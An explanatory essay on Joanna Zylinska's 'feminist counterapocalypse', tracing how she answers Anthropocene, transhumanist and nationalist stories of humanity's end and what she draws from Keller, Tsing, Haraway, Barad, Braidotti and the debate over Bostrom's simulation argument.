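# Joanna Zylinska's feminist counterapocalypse and its intellectual sources

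## The stories about the end of humanity that Zylinska answers

The feminist counterapocalypse is the media philosopher Joanna Zylinska's proposal for how to face ecological and technological danger. It starts from the vulnerability people share with one another and with other living things, and the responsibility this brings. It rejects both the expectation of a final catastrophe and the hope that technology will rescue humanity from one.

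Zylinska is a writer, artist and academic. In *Eco-Thoughts*, an interview in The Believer, she recalls training in literature and philosophy and taking a master's degree in photography when she was already a professor. According to her King's College London profile, *Joanna Zylinska*, she moved there from Goldsmiths in 2021 and is now Professor of Media Philosophy and Critical Digital Practice. She presented her feminist counterapocalypse in *The End of Man* (2018), a book of some seventy pages that the University of Minnesota Press made free to read and copy. A six-minute film of still photographs, *Exit Man*, accompanies it. She wrote the book in response to the events of 2016, when British voters chose to leave the European Union and American voters elected Donald Trump. She describes the book's manner as ironic and lighthearted. It is also a polemic, and her accounts of other writers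 do not always match what they wrote.

### A plot from the Book of Revelation

The crisis Zylinska addresses is called the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which human activity has changed the Earth irreversibly. Its supporters variously date its start to early agriculture, the Industrial Revolution, or the surge in population and energy use after 1945. Geologists had not agreed to adopt the epoch when she wrote, and their international union rejected it in 2024. Her argument doesn't depend much on this decision, because she treats the Anthropocene mainly as a story, which some people use to indict capitalism and others use to praise human ingenuity and promote nuclear power or geoengineering.

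Zylinska finds a much older plot beneath the story, that of the Book of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible. There, the breaking of a seal brings an earthquake, a black sun and falling stars, and kings and slaves alike hide among the rocks. A new heaven and a new earth follow, and the saved live in a New Jerusalem, with a river of life and a tree that feeds them without limit. Redemption follows destruction, and the ending is fixed from the start. Zylinska uses the word "finalism" for this kind of thinking, which treats present troubles as steps towards an end already settled. She objects that people who think this way moralise about the end and neglect who holds power now, a point she takes from the theologian Catherine Keller.

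Zylinska matches some of Revelation's images with modern ones. Smoke from fossil fuels darkens the sun, mining makes land collapse, and the biblical islands that move out of their places become the Maldives and the Solomon Islands, threatened by rising seas. These parallels prove little, since the sea is rising whether or not an ancient author imagined it, and Zylinska does not deny climate change. She gives more weight to the second half of the plot, the rescue, which she thinks secular writers have also kept. In their versions, salvation comes from "a secularized yet godlike elsewhere", and people either become gods or leave for the heavens. She adds a third response, in which people stay where they are and keep others out.

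### Upgrading the human

Mark Lynas, a journalist and former environmental activist who once destroyed genetically modified crops, came to believe that the green movement was making things worse, for instance when its opposition to nuclear plants led to coal plants in their place. His book *The God Species* (2011) rests on the idea of nine "planetary boundaries", limits that humanity must not cross if the Earth is to keep supporting civilisation. They include climate change, ocean acidification, nitrogen use and the loss of species. The cover text on Lynas's website calls for more nuclear power and genetic engineering as a way to stay within these limits.

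For Zylinska this is solutionism, the treatment of political problems as technical ones. She points out that Lynas dismisses calls to limit growth or question the market, and that he writes of humanity as one agent with one set of wishes. This hides the fact that any attempt to manage the planet will burden some people far more than others. She also mocks his opening, which retells the making of the biologist Craig Venter's synthetic bacterium in 2010 as a new Genesis. She objects that Venter's team only put a manufactured genome into an existing cell.

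Lynas himself concedes in the opening chapter of his book, subtitled *How the Planet Can Survive the Age of Humans*, that Venter "didn't quite achieve" life from scratch, since the host cell was arguably alive already. Zylinska also leaves out the planetary boundaries, which the reviewer in Scientific American's *God species review* gave as the one reason to read the book. Lynas accepts limits on what the planet can bear, though he rejects limits on economic growth, so his position is less boastful than she makes it. Her political question still stands, because a boundary for nitrogen doesn't determine whose farms must use less fertiliser.

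While Lynas wants people to manage the planet, the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes about people re-engineering themselves. Harari (2016) begins *Homo Deus* by claiming that humanity has largely brought famine, plague and war under control and will therefore look for new projects. *The looming struggle for eternal youth* (2016), an excerpt from the book, argues that modern people regard each cause of death as a technical fault and believe the right to life has no expiry date. It concludes that once doctors have beaten cancer, they will have no reason to stop short of Alzheimer's disease, or of old age itself. In a talk also titled *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) said that *Homo sapiens* would very probably disappear within a century or two because people would turn themselves into something else, not because robots would kill them.

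Zylinska quotes Harari's line "equality is out—immortality is in" as his conclusion. In its original context, the line ends a passage about the ambitions of the investor Peter Thiel. A little further on, Harari calls hopes of eternal youth in this century "premature" and predicts bitter disappointment for anyone who takes them too seriously. She also does not report his warnings. In the talk, Harari feared that the rich would buy biological advantages and split humanity into castes, and that states, which built schools and hospitals because they needed soldiers and workers, would lose interest in people they no longer needed.

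Harari is therefore a poor example of a believer in salvation by upgrade. The charge of finalism fits him better. He told GE that the ascent to godlike powers was "a concrete prediction" that business as usual would bring about, though Zylinska notes that in the book he calls forecasts over such a span a waste of time. She also objects that he writes the history of a self-contained species that steers itself into the future, and this complaint is the closest to her own proposal. His account leaves out the microbes, animals, machines and political arrangements on which any human life depends, as well as Harari himself as the narrator.

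### Leaving Earth

The physicist Stephen Hawking argued for going into space in a 2016 foreword, which Time reported. He wrote that a nuclear war or an engineered virus could wipe out life on Earth, and that humanity had no future if it stayed. Meyer (2018) recounts that Hawking gave humanity roughly 1,000 more years on Earth in late 2016 and cut this to 100 half a year later.

Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, told a congress in Mexico in September 2016 that humanity could either stay on Earth and eventually die out or become "a multi-planetary species". Zylinska, drawing on press reports of the speech, describes a plan for a first departure in 2022, which did not happen, and a colony of a million people on Mars within forty to a hundred years. The first travellers had to be "prepared to die".

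Zylinska's reply is mainly about the kind of person these plans have for a hero: a bold pioneer, or a pure mind free of its body. She hardly discusses the risks, and does not ask how likely an engineered pandemic is or whether a colony on Mars would survive one on Earth. She draws on the anthropologist Hélène Mialet's study of Hawking, who could work only through a computer, a speech synthesiser, nurses, assistants and students. Mialet does not present him as an exception, since other great men of science also relied on wives, secretaries, cleaners and laboratories, though the legend of the lone genius depended on nobody noticing this. Zylinska sees the same omission in the dream of Mars, which features a few brave men and leaves out everyone who keeps them alive.

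That is a fair criticism of the legend, but it applies less well to Hawking's own views. In a late 2016 article quoted by GeekWire, he wrote that space colonies might be a few hundred years away and that, for now, people had only one planet and needed to work together to protect it. He also called on elites to learn "a measure of humility" in that article, according to *Hawking on existential risk, inequality, and humility* (2016), a notice from CSER, a research centre he advised. He wanted nations to remove the barriers between them, which puts him on Zylinska's side against the next group.

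### Closing borders

People who want closed borders say they are defending sovereignty, control over immigration, and a way of life they expect to lose. Zylinska's examples include Viktor Orbán's Hungary, which refused the European Union's plan for migrants in the name of national sovereignty, and members of an American far-right party who told a reporter they were resisting the "looming extinction of the white race". She does not think all the voters behind such movements are simply bigots. Following the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, she argues that when democratic politics does little more than keep markets running, demagogues can give voice to people's frustration. She thinks centrist politicians then make things worse by condemning those voters while borrowing their demands.

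Zylinska calls this response encystment. The term comes from *Summa Technologiae*, a philosophical treatise by the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem that Zylinska translated into English. Lem imagines a civilisation that receives more information from nature than it can handle and begins to lose control of its own stability. One way out is to build "a world within a world", an artificial shell with no direct link to nature outside. The shell delays the crisis, though perhaps not for long. Zylinska applies the idea to people. For her, walls, travel bans and exits from unions are shells against a supposed excess of foreigners. Inside them, leaders promise a return to a lost time of plenty, so here too redemption comes after sacrifice.

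This works well enough as a description. But Zylinska also asks whether talk of the Anthropocene has itself fed white supremacism, by making one group's feared decline seem as large as a planetary extinction. She has little evidence for this. The best is a journalist's remark that the far right sees white people as "melting away like the icecaps", and the simile may well be the journalist's own. None of the nationalists she quotes mentions the Anthropocene. She admits to "rather thick brushstrokes" and allows that the link between populism and planetary crisis may be unwitting, so the link remains a suggestion.

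### Why the hero is "Man"

Zylinska calls these stories masculinist. She titles her chapter on the Anthropocene "Men Repair the World for Me", a joking reference to "Men Explain Things to Me" (2008) by the American writer Rebecca Solnit. In that essay, Solnit recalls a wealthy man at a party who lectured her about an important new book on the photographer Eadweard Muybridge. Solnit had written the book, and her friend told him so several times before he took it in. After a pause, he went on lecturing.

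Zylinska objects most to the "gendered mode and tenor" of stories about the end of humanity and to the figure at their centre. This figure is Man, with a capital letter, who stands apart from women, animals and microbes and claims dominion over them. He suffers from the mess he has made, then overcomes it by his own cleverness. The sex of the storytellers troubles her less, although the scientific working group on the Anthropocene listed only one woman among its 29 members when it first met, in 2014. She remarks that she would sooner quote Barack Obama on healthcare than Sarah Palin. She is equally critical of a woman's account of male decline, Hanna Rosin's "The End of Men" (2010), which argued that the modern service economy suits women better. She objects that Rosin turns relations between the sexes into a contest with one winner and treats the economy that put so many men out of work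 as a fact of nature.

The theorist Claire Colebrook supplies the history behind the complaint. For decades feminist, postcolonial and disability scholars had argued that the supposedly universal human of Western thought was really a white, able-bodied, heterosexual man. The idea of the Anthropocene then presented humanity as a single culprit and a single rescuer, and in Colebrook's words "'man' has returned". Even the postcolonial historian Dipesh Chakrabarty began to write about the species as a whole, because he thought climate science challenged the methods his field had developed for studying empire and decolonisation. Zylinska answers persuasively that urgency is no excuse for forgetting what those methods had uncovered about who counts as human. It is less clear that "masculinist" is the best word for everything she criticises, because she also describes separation from nature and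 mastery over other species as human exceptionalism, and women can share these faults.

The title of her book refers to the end of one dominant idea of the human. "I'm not predicting, or even desiring, the extinction of all white men!" she told The Believer. She also worries about men's lives, citing suicide as the leading cause of death among British men under 45. She connects it with the loss of industrial work and of the heroic role that went with it.

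### Where AI comes in

AI has a small part in the 2018 book, mostly as the means by which Man is supposed to ascend. Zylinska names it on the first page as a route to rescue, "an actual upgrade of humans to the status of gods", and later mentions the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that an artificial superintelligence will merge with the human mind or even take it over.

The darker version appears a little later, in *The End of Man, One More Time*, an April 2018 post on her publisher's blog. There, Zylinska connects "apocalyptic prophecies about AI replacing 'us'" with climate change, dwindling resources and the extinction of species. She sees the return of robots and androids to the screen as a response to those troubles, though not always a conscious one. Her examples are two television series and *Blade Runner 2049*. These may reflect the mood of audiences, but they cannot show why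 any researcher fears AI. She adds that a feminist counterapocalypse would not oppose technology as such and would make room for men who have lost their jobs to AI.

In her interview with The Believer, which came after the book, Zylinska said that the people building AI expect a superintelligence and take on the task of ensuring that it does not want to wipe out humanity, which casts them as "both creators and saviors". Meanwhile, far less powerful systems were already taking the skill out of people's jobs and feeding a global surveillance apparatus.

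## What a feminist counterapocalypse is

Zylinska answers these stories in one short chapter, which she first wrote as a catalogue essay for an art exhibition in Florida. She calls it a "micro-vision" and says early in the book that she will not offer large-scale solutions to ecological problems. Instead, she offers a different picture of the person who faces the danger. She replaces Man, who stands outside the world and either repairs it or leaves it, with people who depend on others from the start and therefore owe them something.

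### Keller's word and Keller's irony

Zylinska takes the word "counterapocalypse" from Catherine Keller's *Apocalypse Now and Then* (1996). Keller describes there the "apocalypse habit", people's tendency to understand crises as the end of the world. Lynch, in *A Political Theology of the World That Ends*, quotes her description of the habit as "destructive, and perhaps first of all self-destructive".

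Keller wants to keep part of apocalyptic thinking rather than stop talking about the end of the world altogether. *Nightmares of a Dying World and the Dream of a Counter‐Apocalypse* (Keller, 2021) explains that the Book of Revelation gave hope to persecuted Christians by showing them, in code, the hidden weakness of the Roman Empire. Later revolutionary movements drew on the same force, and she thinks the American religious right has since captured it. A counter-apocalypse therefore borrows the form of apocalypse to interrupt the habit of talking about the end of the world. It imitates the solemn tone of the original ironically and keeps the anger at injustice.

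Zylinska's title works this way. It sounds like a prophecy of human extinction, but it refers only to the end of Man, so a reader who was alarmed has to ask whose end they feared.

Keller reads Revelation more favorably than Zylinska does. In *Facing Apocalypse*, Keller (2022) points out that the Greek word means "unveiling", that the world does not end in the Bible, and that the New Jerusalem comes down to earth and takes nobody away to heaven. Keller is a theologian who does not believe in an all-controlling God, so she sees the future as open and thinks every moment holds possibilities that people may or may not take up. Zylinska leaves this theology out and finds other grounds for hope in a book about mushrooms.

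### The argument in five steps

Zylinska writes as an essayist and doesn't number her claims, but the argument runs like this:

1. Precarity is the general condition. Tsing (2015), in *The Mushroom at the End of the World*, defines it as "life without the promise of stability". People used to think of it as the fate of the unlucky. Tsing argues that insecure work and a damaged planet now make it the ordinary state of things, in rich countries as well as poor ones.
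2. A self already consists of others. Tsing calls this "contamination": encounters change people, and nobody comes to an encounter pure. Zylinska adds relationality, the view that relations come before the separate things they connect.
3. Responsibility comes before any choice. Nobody decides to depend on others, so nobody can refuse the obligations that come with it. Zylinska takes this from the philosophers Emmanuel Levinas and Judith Butler.
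4. People must account for the distinctions they draw. They cannot leave the human standpoint and think like a bat. They will go on dividing the world into things and valuing some above others, and Zylinska asks them to answer for these divisions, which she calls "agential cuts" after Karen Barad.
5. The aim is a "good-enough" world, always imperfect and open to revision. This phrase is Tsing's too. Once people count pests and diseases among the beings they live with, they can't hope for harmony. The philosopher Isabelle Stengers supplies a companion thought, that the Earth is indifferent to human plans.

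Zylinska draws mainly on Keller and Tsing. She takes the name, the tone and the concern for justice from Keller, and most of the content from Tsing. Butler and Levinas get about a page between them. Near the end, she introduces an idea from Stengers that she says "could perhaps serve as a model".

The weakest step in the argument is from dependence to responsibility. A person depends on their gut bacteria, and a tumour is made of their own cells, but they don't owe the tumour anything. Zylinska sees the difficulty and says that being vulnerable to others does not mean passively accepting every intrusion, whether by fungi or by cancer cells. But then people need something besides entanglement to decide which intrusions to welcome and which to fight.

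### Mushroom pickers in a ruined forest

Tsing, an anthropologist, did fieldwork between 2004 and 2011 on the matsutake, a wild mushroom prized in Japan as an autumn delicacy and an expensive gift. It grows among pines in forests that humans have disturbed. By the mid-1970s it had become rare in Japan because villagers had stopped cutting firewood in nearby woods, so broadleaf trees had shaded out the pines. Prices soared, and importers looked abroad.

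One of the places they found was the eastern side of Oregon's Cascade Mountains. By the 1980s, loggers had taken the great ponderosa pines there, and the Forest Service had spent decades putting out the fires that ponderosas need to reproduce. Thickets of spindly lodgepole pine spread instead. Oregon matsutake appear only after lodgepoles have been growing for forty to fifty years. The trees reach that age because foresters suppress fire, so a policy meant to protect timber also produced an unplanned crop of luxury mushrooms.

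The pickers had lived through ruin as well. Most of the commercial pickers in the region are refugees from Laos and Cambodia, many of whom reached the United States in the 1980s, just as the government was cutting welfare. They had little money or Western schooling, but those who had fought in the jungle knew how to find their way in an unfamiliar forest. Disabled white veterans, Native Americans and undocumented Latinos pick there too. The pickers have no employer, wages or benefits, and in a year without mushrooms they still have to cover their expenses.

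Tsing calls this "collaborative survival". The fungus nourishes the trees, the trees support the fungus, and the pickers live off both. She contrasts this with the individual of standard economics and population genetics, who uses encounters to get what he wants and is unchanged by them. In an everyday example, she sprains her ankle and leans on a stout stick to walk, becoming "a woman-and-stick".

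Collaboration in this sense need not be friendly, or even innocent. Tsing describes how Vang Pao, a Hmong general in Laos, recruited whole villages and clans to fight for the United States, helped by his control over opium transport and by the CIA's deliveries of rice. That war helped form the ethnic groups that now keep separate camps in the Oregon woods. She says such survivors are hard to judge, since some climbed over other people's bodies to get there.

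The case is good evidence that selves consist of others, because neither the forest nor the pickers can be understood without the loggers, soldiers and Japanese shoppers who shaped them. It is also good evidence that life can go on, and even offer some freedom, in a place that industry has used up, though it doesn't settle whether anybody should have to live like that.

### Who makes the demand

Butler and Levinas help bridge the gap between dependence and responsibility because they start from the demand another person makes on me, not from biology. In Zylinska's reading of Levinas, I experience another person's vulnerability as an accusation, and I have to justify my comfort while someone else's life is in danger. Butler's *Precarious Life* (2004) applies this idea to politics, using the cases of war victims, refugees and people whom the media present as enemies of the state, who are harder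 to sympathise with. Such a person both threatens my sense of security and asks something of me. People who deny that they share this vulnerability protect themselves by dividing people according to gender, race, class and bodily ability.

Both philosophers write about human beings, but Zylinska wants to include forests and fungi. She admits that their ethics is humanist. She argues that it can be extended because they have already given up the idea of the self-sufficient individual, so Tsing only takes Butler's thought further. But a mushroom can't accuse me as a refugee can. Zylinska's best reply is that responsibility is one-way, because only beings who can say "I" are able to reflect on their situation and respond to it. Humans are therefore responsible whoever or whatever they owe. This explains who is responsible, but not what anyone owes a fungus or what to do when the needs of refugees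 and of a forest conflict. She calls the ethics "non-normative", meaning that it is a call to responsibility without rules for how to act.

Stengers uses the name Gaia for the Earth as a set of interacting systems of air, water, rock and living things. She describes Gaia as an "intrusion" into human history that happens without regard to what people want, rather than as a kindly Mother Nature. Zylinska uses the idea to move humans from the centre of the action to its edge, while still holding them responsible for what they do. She thinks a politics has to follow this humility, but all she says of its goal, again following Stengers, is that the future should not be barbaric.

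### Resignation, inequality and worlds that have already ended

Scholarly reviews of Zylinska's book are hard to find, and some of the most useful criticism comes from readers of Tsing and Keller.

Treating precarity as simply how things are raises the question of why anyone should resist it. Zylinska denies that Tsing's proposal is a form of resignation, and Tsing says that the resilience of matsutake is no excuse for further damage. Tsing can also point to action by volunteers in Japan, who have been restoring the old village woodlands since the 1970s, partly in the hope of bringing the mushrooms back. But in a largely admiring review, *As Fragile as a Matsutake*, Riotor and Tasset (2018) find that Tsing has less to say about resisting or radically changing capitalism than about ways of living on its margins. They also notice that she treats precarious work as an experiment in how to live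 after progress, and no longer as an exception to put right. A union that campaigns for sick pay depends on treating such work as an exception. Tsing admits that she hardly knows how to think about justice without progress.

Zylinska tries to fill this gap with Keller's "drive for justice". It helps, because someone who accepts that no future is guaranteed can still object to how harm is distributed, so Zylinska's proposal doesn't amount to resignation. In her interview with The Believer, Zylinska went further and said that any serious planetary politics would need a more radical vision of life after capitalism. The chapter contains no such vision, so it doesn't tell readers what to fight for.

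Calling precarity universal also risks hiding who suffers most. Riotor and Tasset observe that the word shifts its meaning in Tsing's book, referring sometimes to the pickers' lack of steady employment and sometimes to a vulnerability that everyone shares. A tenured professor is precarious only in the second sense. Butler holds that all humans are vulnerable but that political circumstances expose some of them far more than others. In *Frames of War* (2009), she called the shared condition "precariousness" and the unequal exposure "precarity". Zylinska reports the substance of this distinction but uses one word for both. She could adopt Butler's terms without weakening her argument, because her claim about responsibility needs only the shared vulnerability, and the unequal exposure is something she wants people to account for.

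Many Indigenous writers object to talk of a coming apocalypse because their peoples have already lived through one. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte argues that some Indigenous people live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Lynch likewise notes that the arrival of Europeans in the Americas ended many Indigenous worlds, and that the killing was so extensive that it probably cooled the climate. Anyone who announces the end of "the world" must therefore say whose world they mean. In The Immanent Frame's *The coloniality of apocalypse* (2021), a writer born in Puerto Rico reflects on a disaster that killed thousands there and refuses to rush to equate it with extreme weather elsewhere.

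Zylinska accepts the point. She told The Believer that apocalypse "is not distributed equally" and that many peoples have already experienced extinction. In *Interview with Benedetta Milani*, Zylinska (2026) says that the world has always been in a state of collapse, though different ethnic and social groups have not felt it at the same time or with the same intensity. She puts the qualification about different groups in brackets, but it should be central to her case. If peoples have survived earlier apocalypses, they know more than most about living without guarantees, yet her chapter on the counterapocalypse draws on no Indigenous writer.

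Lynch also thinks Keller's playful approach avoids the certainty that a real call for the end of the world requires. He defends such a call, provided that "the world" means the imperial project of forcing one way of life on everybody. Zylinska is closer to him than her debt to Keller suggests, since she too wants the rule of Man over everyone else's story to end for good.

### From apocalypse to collapse

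In the May 2026 interview, Zylinska revised her account of apocalyptic thinking, saying that people now talk less about apocalypse and more about collapse. Collapse sounds more sober and scientific and doesn't promise redemption, but she thinks it serves the same purpose of replacing political uncertainty with a certain ending. It brings anxiety, fatigue and resignation rather than the fear and urgency that apocalypse brought.

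This is a cleaner division than she made before. She had told The Believer that apocalyptic stories immobilise people, citing an essay in which the novelist Jonathan Franzen wrote that the "climate apocalypse" was coming and that nobody could prevent it. By her later definition, that essay belongs with collapse. Keller also blames the apocalypse habit for the sense of futility among liberals who have decided it is too late. So fatigue isn't new, and the change may be mostly in vocabulary.

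Her films show the same shift. In *Exit Man* (2017), black-and-white photographs of skulls, toy animals and city signs dissolve into one another while a distorted voice asks what kinds of coexistence people want once unbridled progress is no longer possible. */collapse* (2026) draws on the mood of calm resignation in the Reddit forum of that name, where users discuss the breakdown of civilisation. She says the new film does not stage a counterapocalypse. She wants it to make viewers sensitive again to stories that have worn them out, and she leaves it unresolved.

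All this assumes that the way people tell a story about danger affects what they then do. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) provide a partial check in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which reports an experiment with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They tested eleven short interventions suggested by experts and measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, intention to share information, and effort on a task that led to tree planting. Most of the effects were small and appeared largely among people who were not already sceptical about climate change. Making the problem feel closer strengthened belief by 2.3 per cent, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support by 2.6 per cent. Stirring up negative emotions raised the intention to share information by 12.1 per cent, by far the largest of these effects. No intervention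 increased effort on the tree-planting task, and several reduced it.

The gap between sharing and doing fits Zylinska's suspicion that people can wallow in catastrophe on a screen without acting on it. The support is limited, because briefly feeling bad is different from following a story with a fixed ending, and the researchers did not compare apocalypse with collapse. Their result is also awkward for her because none of the gentler approaches increased effort either, which suggests that the tone of the story may not be the main thing holding people back.

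## What Zylinska takes from Haraway, Barad and Braidotti

Zylinska takes the tone of the counterapocalypse from Keller and its best example from Tsing. Its picture of the person comes largely from feminist theory, much of it about science, which she discusses only briefly in *The End of Man* (2018). She describes that book as a follow-up to an earlier one and says it engages less with philosophy than with journalism, industry talk and politics. Several of her sources therefore get only a name and a footnote, and their arguments are easier to find in the earlier book. *Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene* (Zylinska, 2014) sets out an ethics without fixed values, drawing on Donna Haraway, Karen Barad, Rosi Braidotti and, a good deal, on Henri Bergson, the French philosopher of time.

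### Seeing from somewhere

Haraway, a biologist turned historian of science, argued in her 1988 essay "Situated Knowledges" that everyone sees from a particular body and with particular instruments, and can be objective only by admitting this and answering for what they see. Even a satellite image of a forest has a point of view, because somebody paid for the satellite and decided which colour would stand for healthy trees. Haraway was rejecting the two positions that seemed open to feminist critics of science. One was the ideal of an observer with no body, place or interests, which she called the "god trick" of pretending to see everything from nowhere. The other was relativism, which treats every claim to knowledge as just a move in a struggle for power. She thought this was the same trick in reverse, since a person who treats all viewpoints as equal also avoids speaking from any particular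 one.

In *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003), Haraway turned from asking how people know things to asking what people are. Dogs and humans have shaped each other over thousands of years, so neither was fully formed before the two met. Haraway trained her own dog for agility contests and writes that the handler has as much to learn as the dog. She dislikes calling dogs furry children, because a dog is a different kind of creature and deserves respect as one.

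*The End of Man* relies on the second work for relationality. Zylinska credits Haraway and Barad with a model of the self that can replace the man who looks at the world as his "possession and playground". She cites the 1988 essay only for the word "situated", which she applies to life when arguing about whether life could run on a computer. Life in this sense is a process that takes place across a whole organism or a cluster of organisms. Zylinska uses the word to say what life is, whereas Haraway used it to ask who is looking. Haraway's question matters more in places where Zylinska doesn't cite the essay, such as her complaint that Harari leaves himself out of his own story.

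Zylinska uses the idea more fully in the 2014 book. She asks readers to think on the scale of the universe, so that they remember how small a part of it they see. She borrows the phrase "derangement of scale" from the critic Timothy Clark to describe the habit of treating filling the kettle only halfway as a way to save the planet. She offers as a remedy Goldilocks, the uninvited guest who tries things until she finds the right size. Zylinska and her co-author Sarah Kember place Goldilocks in a line of feminist figures that includes Haraway's cyborg and Braidotti's nomad.

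Zylinska neglects the defence of objectivity in Haraway's essay. Haraway wanted feminists to be able to say that some accounts of the world are better than others. Zylinska often asks who tells a story and what it hides, but much less often whether it is true. She can therefore discuss Hawking's fear of an engineered virus without asking how likely one is.

Haraway's *Staying with the Trouble* (2016) is a closer match for the counterapocalypse than either of these works. It rejects both the faith that a technical fix will arrive in time and the attitude that it is too late for anything to be worth trying. The bibliography of Zylinska's manuscript omits it, although her text lists "Chthulucene", Haraway's alternative to the Anthropocene, among the rival names. This needn't mean that she borrowed without credit. Haraway, Tsing and Stengers draw on one another's work, so a writer who had absorbed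 the other two would reach a position close to Haraway's. Zylinska (2025), in *Bio-AI*, does cite the book, and uses its title phrase for the hard work of living with difference and struggle. Haraway's book could have helped her in 2018, because its examples include Navajo weaving and a video game that Iñupiat storytellers helped to create, and the chapter on the counterapocalypse has no such examples.

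### Bohr's apparatus and Barad's cut

Barad earned a doctorate in theoretical particle physics before turning to feminist theory, and the idea of the agential cut comes from the physicist Niels Bohr's account of measurement. To measure a particle's position, an experimenter needs a part of the apparatus that stays fixed, such as a photographic plate bolted to the bench, so that a mark on it has a definite place. To measure the particle's momentum, the experimenter needs a part that can move, because its recoil shows how hard the particle struck it, so the same plate can't measure both at once.

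Werner Heisenberg first explained this limit by saying that the particle has both a position and a momentum, and that measuring one disturbs the other. Barad reads Bohr as making the more radical claim that "position" has no definite meaning without an arrangement that has fixed parts, so there is no hidden value to disturb. The result describes the particle and the apparatus together, a whole that Bohr called a phenomenon.

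Bohr also gave the example of a man in a dark room with a stick. If he holds it loosely, he feels the stick itself, which is then the object he is examining. If he grips it firmly, he feels the furniture through it, and the stick becomes part of the observer. The line between observer and observed depends on how he holds the stick. Barad calls drawing such a line within a practice an agential cut. Once the cut is made, different people can check the same result, so the cut is not a matter of opinion.

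Barad then extends this from the laboratory to everything else. *Posthumanist Performativity* has as an epigraph the critic Steve Shaviro's question of where people got the "strange idea" that nature, unlike culture, has no history. For Barad, matter takes part in drawing boundaries whether or not a human is present. Barad replaces "interaction", which suggests that two finished things meet, with "intra-action", in which the things take shape through the meeting, so relations precede the things related. Because a different arrangement would have produced a different boundary, those who take part in a cut are answerable for it.

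Zylinska combines this with Bergson's view that the mind cuts the continuous flow of time into "solids" because they are easier to handle. Most cuts happen without human involvement. In 2014 she defined ethics as taking responsibility for the few cuts that people can make or refrain from making, with a pun that ethical "de-cisions" are material "in-cisions". Her demand in *The End of Man* that people answer for the divisions they draw comes from this idea of ethics.

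Her discussion of attempts to revive extinct species illustrates this idea. Some biologists hope to bring back the passenger pigeon, which died out in the early twentieth century, by putting its DNA into living band-tailed pigeons. The cut here is the decision that a pigeon is essentially its genes. For Zylinska, the project treats the bird as a separate item that people can reinsert into the world. She objects that an organism and its environment form each other, and that the project favours the "useful and the cute" over the conditions in which species live or die.

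The idea changes when Zylinska takes it from Barad. In Barad's account, nobody makes the cut from outside the practice, because the practice produces the observer as well as the observed. Zylinska writes of people cutting into life with a "double-edged scalpel of responsibility and necessity", which makes them look rather like the old self-contained subject. She tries to prevent this by calling the human being one more temporary cut in the flow of matter. But she still needs somebody to hold responsible, and that person has to exist long enough to answer for what they did.

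Zylinska also leaves out Barad's physics, but this doesn't weaken her ethics. Physicists still disagree about what measurement does, but resolving that disagreement wouldn't change the fact that a government decides who may stay when it separates refugees from economic migrants.

### Braidotti, mostly in the footnotes

Like Zylinska, the philosopher Rosi Braidotti objects to the concept of Man. In *The Posthuman* (2013), she wants to abandon that concept but keep a subject, because somebody has to act and answer for their actions. Her posthuman subject exists through its ties to other people, other species and machines. Zylinska quotes her definition of this subject as "constituted in and by multiplicity" and yet "still grounded and accountable".

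Braidotti's affirmative ethics comes from Spinoza by way of Gilles Deleuze. She judges an action by whether it increases or reduces what those involved can do and the relations they can enter into. Affirmation in this sense acknowledges pain and is different from cheerfulness. Villagers who have lost their river to a dam may grieve, for example, but the ethical work lies in turning that grief into something they can act on together.

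The main text of *The End of Man* never discusses Braidotti. Zylinska cites Braidotti's *The Posthuman* only in the bibliography and in one note, as part of a list of recent works on posthumanism. This is evidence of a shared outlook, but not enough to document a borrowing. In *Minimal Ethics*, Zylinska does borrow from Braidotti, whose definition of the ethical subject she uses. She also includes Braidotti among the "Brilliant Bees", her joking name for a group of thinkers that includes Bergson and Barad.

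She also gives Zylinska a view of life as a "fundamentally amoral force". On this view, nothing in life itself makes cell growth in pregnancy better than cell growth in cancer. This partly resolves the difficulty about tumours in Zylinska's later argument, because it means people must supply values themselves and can't derive them from their entanglements.

But Zylinska drops Braidotti's test, admittedly a vague one, of whether something enlarges what the parties can do. She says only that people should cut "well" and protect the possibility of life's unfolding, without necessarily protecting any particular form of life, including humans. She writes of learning how to become "extinct better". Elsewhere in the same book, she says that people ought to care about the continued life of individuals, populations "or even species". The two passages are hard to reconcile, and she doesn't say which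 should take priority if they conflict.

### Could a mind run on something else?

Haraway, Barad and Braidotti all contribute to what Zylinska calls critical posthumanism, which rejects the self-contained human individual as the measure of everything. Critical posthumanists think such an individual never existed. Transhumanism has a similar name but almost the opposite aim, since transhumanists hope to give that individual a better body, a longer life or a machine to live in.

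Zylinska stages this quarrel through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", whose central idea Elon Musk and Sam Altman have taken up. Bostrom argues that at least one of these statements is true:

1. The human species is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have enormous computing power.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own evolutionary history.
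3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Let p be the share of civilisations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, q the share of those that run such simulations, and N the average number each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all people is pqN / (pqN + 1). If p and q are each one in a hundred and N is a million, then pqN is 100, and about 99 per cent of people are simulated. Since N could be far larger, the share stays low only if p or q is very close to zero. Otherwise, people who can't tell whether they are simulated should assume that they probably are. Zylinska acknowledges that Bostrom does not claim to know which of the three statements is true.

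The argument depends on substrate-independence, the premise that a mind does not require carbon and neurons and that any material carrying out the right computations could have experiences. Zylinska describes it as the conviction that *life* is a set of computational processes that can run in any medium. This is a different claim, since a bacterium is alive but presumably has no mind, and a conscious computer, if there were one, might not be alive.

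Zylinska's objection draws on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, whose *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) predates Bostrom's paper. Hayles starts from the roboticist Hans Moravec's scenario in which a machine reads a person's brain and transfers the mind to a computer. She traces how researchers in cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication, came to treat information as a pattern that stays the same when it moves from one medium to another. She replies that information always needs some material form, and that the dream of leaving the body behind preserves the old belief that a person is really a mind that owns a body. Zylinska adds that a "life 'thing'" which moves intact from carbon to silicon is the Christian soul under another name.

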